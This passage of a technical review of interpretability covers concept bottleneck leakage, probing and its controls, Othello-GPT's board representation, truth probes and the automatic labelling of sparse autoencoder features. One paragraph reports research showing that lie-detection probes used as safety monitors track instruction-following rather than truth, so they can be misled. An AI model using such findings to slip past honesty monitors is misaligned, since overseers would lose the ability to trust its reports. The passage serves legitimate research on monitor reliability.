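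High accuracy with an automatically written list of concepts can also mislead. Almudévar and colleagues used 64 of the 143 attributes that GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote for pictures of ten everyday classes. A standard bottleneck model reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for an ordinary network, and the strongest penalty reduced the bottleneck model's accuracy only to 70.5%. But the penalty barely worked, since the concept scores removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes before it was applied and 17.6% after. The model's accuracy may therefore not be due to the 64 attributes.

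### Unnamed channels

Another response is to add unnamed neurons to the bottleneck to carry whatever the named concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in their three-concept experiment, hoping that the extra neuron would learn the missing concept and leave the two named scores free of information about it. The neuron did not do so consistently, and the named scores still carried that information.

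Espinosa Zarlenga had more success with a different training objective, which also penalises wrong answers after all the named concepts are set to their true values. This encourages the model to use the named scores for the named concepts and the other neurons for the rest. With only 22 bird attributes, an independent bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds. Adding 500 unnamed neurons and the new objective raised this to 73.3%. Accuracy on the attributes stayed almost the same, and correcting the attribute scores still improved the answers.

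He calls such leakage benign and argues that the model is no less interpretable by the usual measures. For each species, he compared the five neurons with the largest weights in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. However, the gain of almost 26 percentage points shows that the 500 small weights add up to a large effect. The explanation in terms of named concepts is accurate but incomplete, because much of the model's success depends on neurons it doesn't mention. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial and replies that a model without leakage explains no more and makes many more mistakes.

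Corrections are also less dependable than his results suggest. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that his two conditions for benign leakage do not guarantee that a correction helps. The conditions are roughly that the unnamed neurons hold all the useful information the concepts lack, and that information about each named concept stays in its own score. Even when both hold, the species predictor may rely on particular combinations of scores and unnamed activations. A correction changes the score but not the unnamed activations, which can produce a combination that never occurred in training.

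Verghese and colleagues then trained bird models with 50 attributes and unnamed neurons, and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 made the predictions worse on average. Espinosa Zarlenga's objective fixed this, but in 91% of the orders the predictions were still worse at some point than with no corrections. The increases in error were small. A further penalty on harmful single corrections reduced these increases by 93% and lowered the share of affected orders to 51%, with almost no change in accuracy. Both problems were worse when the listed attributes explained less about the species.

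Some newer models represent each concept with a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single score. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared several designs, training each once, and found that concept embeddings leaked almost twice as much information about the answer as ordinary scores. Another design had almost no measured leakage, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the prediction.

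### Text and human users

Bottlenecks can also work on text. Bogani and colleagues built one that uses six concepts, including "time pressure" and "reply request", to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent with 92.3% accuracy. This design would be much harder to apply to a chatbot, which has to choose one word after another on any subject. Nobody has a list of concepts that would determine those choices, so an unnamed channel would probably have to carry most of the information.

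Bogani and colleagues used the email model in a test of whether concepts help people make decisions. They asked 363 people to classify emails and 342 to tell two species of sparrow apart. Some had no help, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could correct those concepts. The model was right on 80% of the examples each person saw.

| Help given | Emails correct | Sparrows correct |
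|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant in either study. But on emails, concepts did help people when the model's answer was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

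About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did so. Those who did were 86% accurate on the sparrows, significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer, though they may simply have been more motivated. There was no such gain for emails, where it is harder to agree on whether a concept such as "time pressure" is present. In both studies, people who made corrections were less likely than those who saw only the answer to think the model could outperform a novice.

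## What does a successful probe show?

Most networks have no concept bottleneck, so researchers usually test whether a network represents a concept by training a probe, a small classifier like the one TCAV uses to find concept vectors. A successful probe shows that the concept can be read from the network's activations. It takes further experiments to show that the network uses the concept, or that the probe has found the intended concept and not a similar one.

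### Training and scoring

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the truth of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". She runs true and false statements through the model and records one layer's activations at the end of each statement, where the model has processed all of it. In the version used by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, she then subtracts the average activations and lets an algorithm find a list of weights *w*, one per neuron, so that

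*p* = σ(*w* · *h*)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here *h* is the list of centred activations, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With two neurons, weights of [2, −1] and activations of [1, 0.5], the product is 1.5 and *p* is 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

A researcher tests the probe on statements that weren't used to train it. One common measure is accuracy, which she should compare with the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent label. Another is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for random guessing and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement higher than every true one.

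A high score shows that the layer contains enough information to work out the concept. But the probe, rather than the network, may be working it out. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang propose measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They also created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy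 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe is hardly better than the first on the real task but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The higher accuracy on the first layer may be because the word is easier to identify from that layer.

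One objection is that the control task is too unlike language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this favours pure memorisation. Selectivity therefore rules out one shortcut, memorisation, and other tasks may need other controls. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would let it recover the answer. Earlier activations do so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

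### Information that a network holds but does not use

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes the property. But the network may not use that property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet a probe could tell past from present in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a similar network trained on the full data, starting from random vectors instead reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

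A natural way to test whether a model uses information is to erase it and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until none beat guessing the most frequent label. Deleting any directions can do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

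| Information erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions deleted | Words correct after | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where phrases begin | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can easily detect where phrases begin, but BERT's last step evidently doesn't need this information, though earlier layers may have used it. Part of speech clearly matters to that step. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage as erasing those relations. In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, erasing phrase beginnings did reduce accuracy, but only from 57.7% to 56.9%.

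Erasure may also remove other information correlated with the concept. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to BERT and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% when they restored part of speech, but only to 73.8% when they restored grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had probably removed other information too.

A later method deletes much less. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training objectives, exactly when the average activations are the same for every class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no concept, the method has to remove at most one direction from suitably rescaled activations. But this only stops linear probes from reading the concept. Suppose that a neuron's activation is −1 or +1, equally often, when a concept is present, and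 0 when it is absent. The average is 0 in both cases, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing, but a rule that ignores the sign separates the two cases perfectly. Later layers could learn such a rule. So even if erasing a concept linearly has no effect, the network may still be using it in another form.

### The colours of the discs in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The model was never given the board or the rules, but its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation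 can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full range of games.

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the model kept track of the board. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the rate of about 26.7% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

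They then tested whether the model used this representation. They adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different colour on one square, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 with the intervention. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. This is strong evidence that the model uses something like a board to choose its moves.

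But the conclusion about non-linearity was mistaken. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model to distinguish "mine" (a disc of the player whose turn it is), "yours" (the opponent's) and "empty". These reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for linear probes using black, white and empty. To see why, suppose that the model has a direction on which "mine" reads +1 and "yours" reads −1:

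| Player to move | Colour of disc | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | +1 |
| Black | white | −1 |
| White | black | −1 |
| White | white | +1 |

Averaged over both players' turns, black and white discs both have a reading of 0 along this direction. A linear probe for "black" therefore can't use it to distinguish the two colours, although the probe can still detect empty squares, which probably accounts for much of its 75% accuracy. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining the reading with whose turn it is.

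The right concept also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a multiple of one vector to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" vector reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

The researchers in 2022 had the concept almost right. They concluded from linear and non-linear probes that the model's representation of the board was complicated. With linear probes alone, they might have concluded that the model barely represented the board. A small error in the researcher's concept can make a representation look absent or complicated, depending on the probe. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions", and admit that "mine" and "yours" seem perfectly sensible in hindsight. People already had this concept, and somebody thought to try it. If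 the model had used a distinction that no person had thought of, the probe results could have looked the same as they did in 2022, and nobody could have suggested better labels.

The corrected account doesn't cover everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses simpler shortcuts when few squares are empty, though changing the board representation still changes its moves late in the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the board from its smallest models, which have one layer, but interventions show that these models don't use that information to choose moves. Still, it is well established that models trained on Othello can represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*,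 Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found evidence of a board representation in seven language models that they trained on the game.

### When a probe learns something else

Othello is unusually convenient for probing because a program can label every square correctly. For most concepts, as with TCAV, people have to supply the labelled examples, which nobody can do for a concept that only the machine has.

Even for a familiar concept such as truth, people can label only some cases. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give "France is hexagonal" as a statement with no clear label. They also stress that a probe learns to predict its training labels, so it may find any property that matches them. On a list of uncontroversial facts, "true" is hard to distinguish from "commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online".

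In their experiments, probes trained on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects were about 82% accurate on scientific facts from outside the training data. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

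Training probes without labels did not help. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that only requires a probe to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The probes often just learned which of the two contained a negation, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

Later work suggests that some models represent truth in a way that carries over to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements at every layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. In some early layers, the probes classified almost all plain statements correctly but almost all negated ones incorrectly. By the middle layers, they worked on both. This difference between layers can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers of a different model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that generalisation depends more on the model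 than on the type of probe. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that training probes on statements together with their opposites improves generalisation.

Truth can also differ from its correlates in cases that don't involve negation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that many truth and lie probes respond to whether the model is following instructions, since honest answers usually do. They built a test in which the correct answer breaks the instructions and the wrong one follows them. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the existing probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answer that followed the instructions as more truthful. The exception scored 0.96 here but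 0 on another test.

The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that truth no longer correlated with obedience. It scored 1.0 on this test and 0.98 on answers given in the role of characters such as a flat-earther. This fix required someone to suspect that obedience was the problem. On a newer model, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for known correlates but only 0.17 on the role-play answers. They infer that other correlates remain to be found, which is a concern for anyone using probes as safety monitors.

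It is also unclear whether a model has one general direction for truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks find dissimilar directions and don't transfer, and concludes that the directions are irreconcilable. But a shared direction could exist even if narrow probes don't find it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe for one kind of lying had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on other kinds of truth, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. This supports a shared direction less than it seems to, because one direction may separate several sets of examples without representing anything they have in common. A probe that also worked on a kind of statement left out of its training would be stronger evidence.

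### Concepts that need more than one direction

A linear probe may also fail because the network stores the concept in a shape other than a straight line. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent times and dates as circles, lines and clusters. If the twelve months lie on a circle, for example, December is next to January. No single direction can put the months in order from 1 to 12, but two directions together give each month's position. "Month" is an ordinary human concept, but we couldn't tell from a linear probe's failure here whether the network shares it.

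*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are separate linear directions "almost certainly false" for today's main type of language model, but says that directions approximate some human concepts well. A useful direction can also hold only part of the information about a concept. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one vector was enough to switch a model's output to another language, but removing that vector did not always stop the model from writing in that language, probably because the information was spread over several dimensions.

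Finally, the direction a probe uses to read a concept may differ from the direction the network uses to represent it. Suppose a network adds [10, 1] to two of its activations whenever a concept is present, and the first activation also varies widely for unrelated reasons. The best probe uses only the second activation, so its direction is [0, 1], which is almost perpendicular to [10, 1]. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two directions can be arbitrarily close to perpendicular unless the vectors' lengths are limited. A researcher who tried to strengthen the concept by adding [0, 1] would change the probe's reading, but could produce activations that the network never produces on its own.

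## What do automatic labels for features assume?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to choose a concept in advance, but researchers still have to work out what each feature responds to. There can be millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. Human concepts then enter the method through that model's vocabulary.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

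A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations *x* into a longer list of numbers *a*, one for each feature, with every negative number set to zero. The decoder has a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's number and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction *x̂* of the original activations. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

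‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so most are zero for any one input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Another common design drops the second term and keeps only the *K* largest feature activations.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activations for "dogs jump" were [2.6, 1.5], the sum of a "dogs" vector [2.0, −0.3] and a "jump" vector [0.6, 1.8]. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for each, with directions of length 1, and λ is 0.1. A perfect reconstruction needs an activity of 2.02 for "dogs" and 1.90 for "jump", so the penalty is 0.39. Leaving out "jump" would reduce the penalty by 0.19 but add an error of 3.6, so both features stay active.

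However, a single feature pointing along [2.6, 1.5] would also reconstruct the activations perfectly, with an activity of 3.00 and a penalty of only 0.30. For this sentence alone, one feature for "dogs jump" is better than separate features for "dogs" and "jump". The autoencoder benefits from separate features only because it has a limited number of features and can reuse these two in many other sentences.

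A sparse autoencoder's training objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They treat whether training recovers any particular structure as a separate question. Nothing in the objective refers to words or people, and training produces a numbered list of unnamed directions.

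### From examples to a label

The usual way of naming them comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to sparse autoencoders:

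1. Run the model on a large body of text, in this case 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and record where each feature is active.
2. Pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, and mark the active tokens and their strengths.
3. Ask a language model for a short description of the pattern.
4. Give only this label to a language model and test whether it can predict the feature's activity on other snippets.

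One feature was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label described words for directional movement, often a return. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the examples with the strongest activations are specific but miss weaker activations, while labels based on examples from the whole range of activations can be too broad.

Bills and colleagues score a label by simulation. The second model predicts how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions *p* and the real activations *a*:

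*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²).

EleutherAI, a research group, discusses a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". On the six words "Please don't stop at the stop", its activations might be 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0. Given the label "the word *stop*", a model would predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 10. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 40/√(30 × 133.3), or 0.63. With a label that mentioned "don't" and "won't", the model would predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, and the score would be 1, because predicting 10 instead of 6 for the only active word doesn't affect the correlation.

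Paulo and colleagues also introduced scores that take less compute. In detection, the scorer reads whole snippets and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer reads snippets with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. People's ratings of how well labels fitted particular snippets had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

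Detection scores depend heavily on the snippets in which the feature is inactive. Suppose a test has ten snippets that activate the "stop" feature, seven with "don't stop" and three with "won't stop". It also has ten that don't activate it. These could be random text that never contains "stop", or hard negatives, chosen to resemble the active snippets, of which eight contain phrases like "bus stop". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active snippets accepted and the share of inactive ones rejected:

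| Label | Active accepted | Score with random text | Score with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 10 of 10 | (1.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.00 | (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 7 of 10 | (0.7 + 1.0)/2 = 0.85 | (0.7 + 1.0)/2 = 0.85 |

The label that is too broad gets a perfect score when tested with random text, but it does worse than the label that is too narrow when tested with hard negatives.

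### Triggers and effects

Most automatic labels describe what triggers a feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such labels are based only on activations and don't take into account how the feature affects the model's behaviour. OpenAI's short summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The label "full stops" would accurately describe the trigger in both cases.

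Other labels describe what a feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple trigger, and its detection score was only 0.6. To score labels of this kind, they strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability that a second model assigns to the label. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some features that seem hard to label may need a different kind of label. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also describes features by their effect on the output, using their weights to identify the tokens they make more likely.

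A label that accurately describes what activates a neuron is poor evidence about the neuron's effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL both as descriptions of what activates the neurons and as claims about their causal role. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence of the causal roles the labels implied.

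### Labels that nearly fit

A feature's match to a human category is easiest to check when the category has sharp boundaries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested 26 such categories, each made up of the tokens that begin with a given letter, in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026). They examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. They counted this feature as a match if at least 70% of the tokens that activated it began with that letter.

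Only 5% of the 936 autoencoder-letter pairs passed this lenient test, and no feature matched a letter exactly. Most often, the feature covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. For example, a feature for *b* was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues say these features roughly track "the letter near the start". A labeller could easily write the close but incorrect label "starts with *b*".

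The network may still have the human category. A linear probe identified the first letter from the same activations with 95.8% accuracy, so the mismatch may come from how the autoencoder divides up the activations. The result is better evidence against treating these features as human categories than against the claim that the network has such categories.

Labels for topics can fail in a similar way. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, made use of the fact that people write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, with an exact conversion between them. Karne selected features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders". If the label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. Across 300 sentences,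 features failed to activate this often:

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Karne acknowledges that the selection method favours English and Russian, so the measured gap between those languages and Serbian is probably too large. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets, where only the script differs. A feature labelled "political leaders" evidently tracks something narrower than political leaders, but that need not be a concept foreign to humans. Someone who reads Serbian badly would also miss some mentions of political leaders, and Karne suggests that the feature misses more of them in languages and scripts the model saw less of in training.

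A label can also be accurate and still fail to identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, 82.1% of the features shared a label with another feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". According to the experts' notes, some of these 101 are active in algebra, some are active in several languages, and some predict "are" or "were". A detection score can't show that a label fits several different features, because it checks the label against one feature at a time.

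The 82.1% figure is probably too high for features in general. The set covers two models and many layers, so the same concept could well recur, and many of its features come from the same area of grammar. McCann expects automatic labels to be worse, but did not test any.

### High scores without the label

The scores can be misleading. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines fuzzing tests for 500 random GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The site cuts each active snippet to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always active and marked. In inactive snippets, the ninth token is almost never marked. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the label, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

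Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. A rule that only counts the marks, without using their reconstructed positions, still scored 0.969. Simulation tests have a similar flaw. In the data that Bills and colleagues released, each neuron's five strongest snippets come first. Predicting activity throughout those five snippets and nowhere else averaged 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions, though Chen chose this rule after seeing the data.

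None of this shows that the language models took the shortcuts. In the few fuzzing items where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Chen also built new snippets for 49 features, cut at random positions. On these, a commercial scoring model reached an average simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among features, so the labels do carry information. But a score of 0.9 means little unless we know what a rule that ignores the label would score on the same data. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also finds that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in scores, which makes them hard to compare across studies.

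Another baseline is an untrained network. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and in several settings the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. Lamsiyah and colleagues and McCann both discuss these experiments. McCann also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines matched trained autoencoders.

A random network still turns each token into its own list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "stop", and "the word *stop*" will be a correct label. The label describes a pattern in the text that is still present in the activations, whether or not the network has learned to use it. Labels that describe a feature's effects may be less vulnerable to this problem. Paulo and colleagues found that their intervention scores distinguished a trained autoencoder from a random one, although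 they did not test a random network.

### What a high score shows

At best, a high score shows that a human phrase predicts when a feature is active on text like that in the test. This supports the presence claim if the feature also affects the output. It doesn't show that the phrase and the feature match on other kinds of text.

The labelling process favours familiar answers because the labeller learned from human writing and has to produce a short phrase. The detection prompt printed in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes the scorer as a linguistics researcher and includes "male pronouns" and "text with negative sentiment" as examples of features. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *DECODE* that a language model usually both writes the label and judges it, and that agreement between several labellers may only reflect shared biases.

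A feature may track something people have no concept for. Its 40 snippets will usually still share some familiar property, which the labeller will probably name. If that property occurs alongside what the feature actually tracks in most text, the label will score well, and the feature will count as evidence that the network uses human concepts. OpenAI's summary accepts that some neurons may represent concepts that people don't understand or have words for, but the labels for these neurons may still score well.

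### Can harder tests expose these labels?

Better tests could catch a wrong label, since it would make wrong predictions. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the evidence for a label weak if it comes only from selected examples, moderate if the label makes accurate predictions on unseen text, and stronger if the label succeeds against hard negatives and similar features.

Such tests do correct some labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, checks the results and revises the label. The first label for one feature described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

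Overall, a revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model that wrote the labels. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each original label competed against up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time.

Testing a label only on unseen text can overstate its accuracy. For one feature associated with *b*, Zhang and colleagues report that a rule written by a language model had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. F1 combines the share of accepted tokens that activate the feature with the share of activating tokens that the rule accepts. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a rule accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. In a sample of 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, the rule accepts 90 correctly and 20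 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.86. On the whole vocabulary, it accepts 9,000 correctly and 18,000 wrongly, and F1 falls to 0.49.

Hard negatives have a different weakness if a person or a language model must think of them. To expose "starts with *b*", someone must suspect that the letter's position matters and try "getBean". For a machine-only concept, the revealing examples would differ in a way people don't notice.

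Negative examples can also come from the network's own activations. McCann proposes comparing texts that activate one feature but not its closest neighbour with texts that do the reverse, and testing whether a judge can use the label to tell them apart. If both features respond to plural nouns, the label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5, no better than chance. The test doesn't require anyone to guess the concept in advance, so it could expose a misleading label even for a machine-only concept, but McCann has not yet run it.

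It is easier to show that a label is wrong than to find a better one. Zhang and colleagues tried four simple descriptions that were broader than the features' letters, including "the letter is among the first two letters" and "contains the letter". They also tried rules of up to 20 words written by a language model. The typical F1 on the whole vocabulary was between 0.55 and 0.65 for all of them. There may be a better description that nobody has tried, or there may be none short enough to be useful.

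## Why do some features resist naming?

People may fail to find a good label for a feature because the network is using a concept they lack, or for more ordinary reasons. Since 2023, estimates of the share of neurons that people can describe have risen from almost none to about 90%. The estimates measure different things, but the size of the increase suggests that many of the early failures to find labels had ordinary causes.

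### From almost none to about 90%

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and these two signs, called poles, can mean different things. Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire audited the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B for the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Based on preliminary audits, Cammarata roughly estimates that 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

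| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Goodfire, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | one layer | GPT-2 | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | neuron | neuron | pole |
| Question | Can a rater form a hypothesis? | Does an automatic label predict the activations? | Do the activations serve one main job? |
| Result | median of 0 out of 14 | about 1.7% | about 90% |

The OpenAI figure could be low because GPT-4 wrote poor labels. The Goodfire figure is higher because it counts poles rather than neurons. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job in only 81% of neurons, and even then the two jobs can be unrelated.

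Whether a feature can be named depends largely on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and these may or may not count as one concept. Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on such choices and says they should not be taken as precise.

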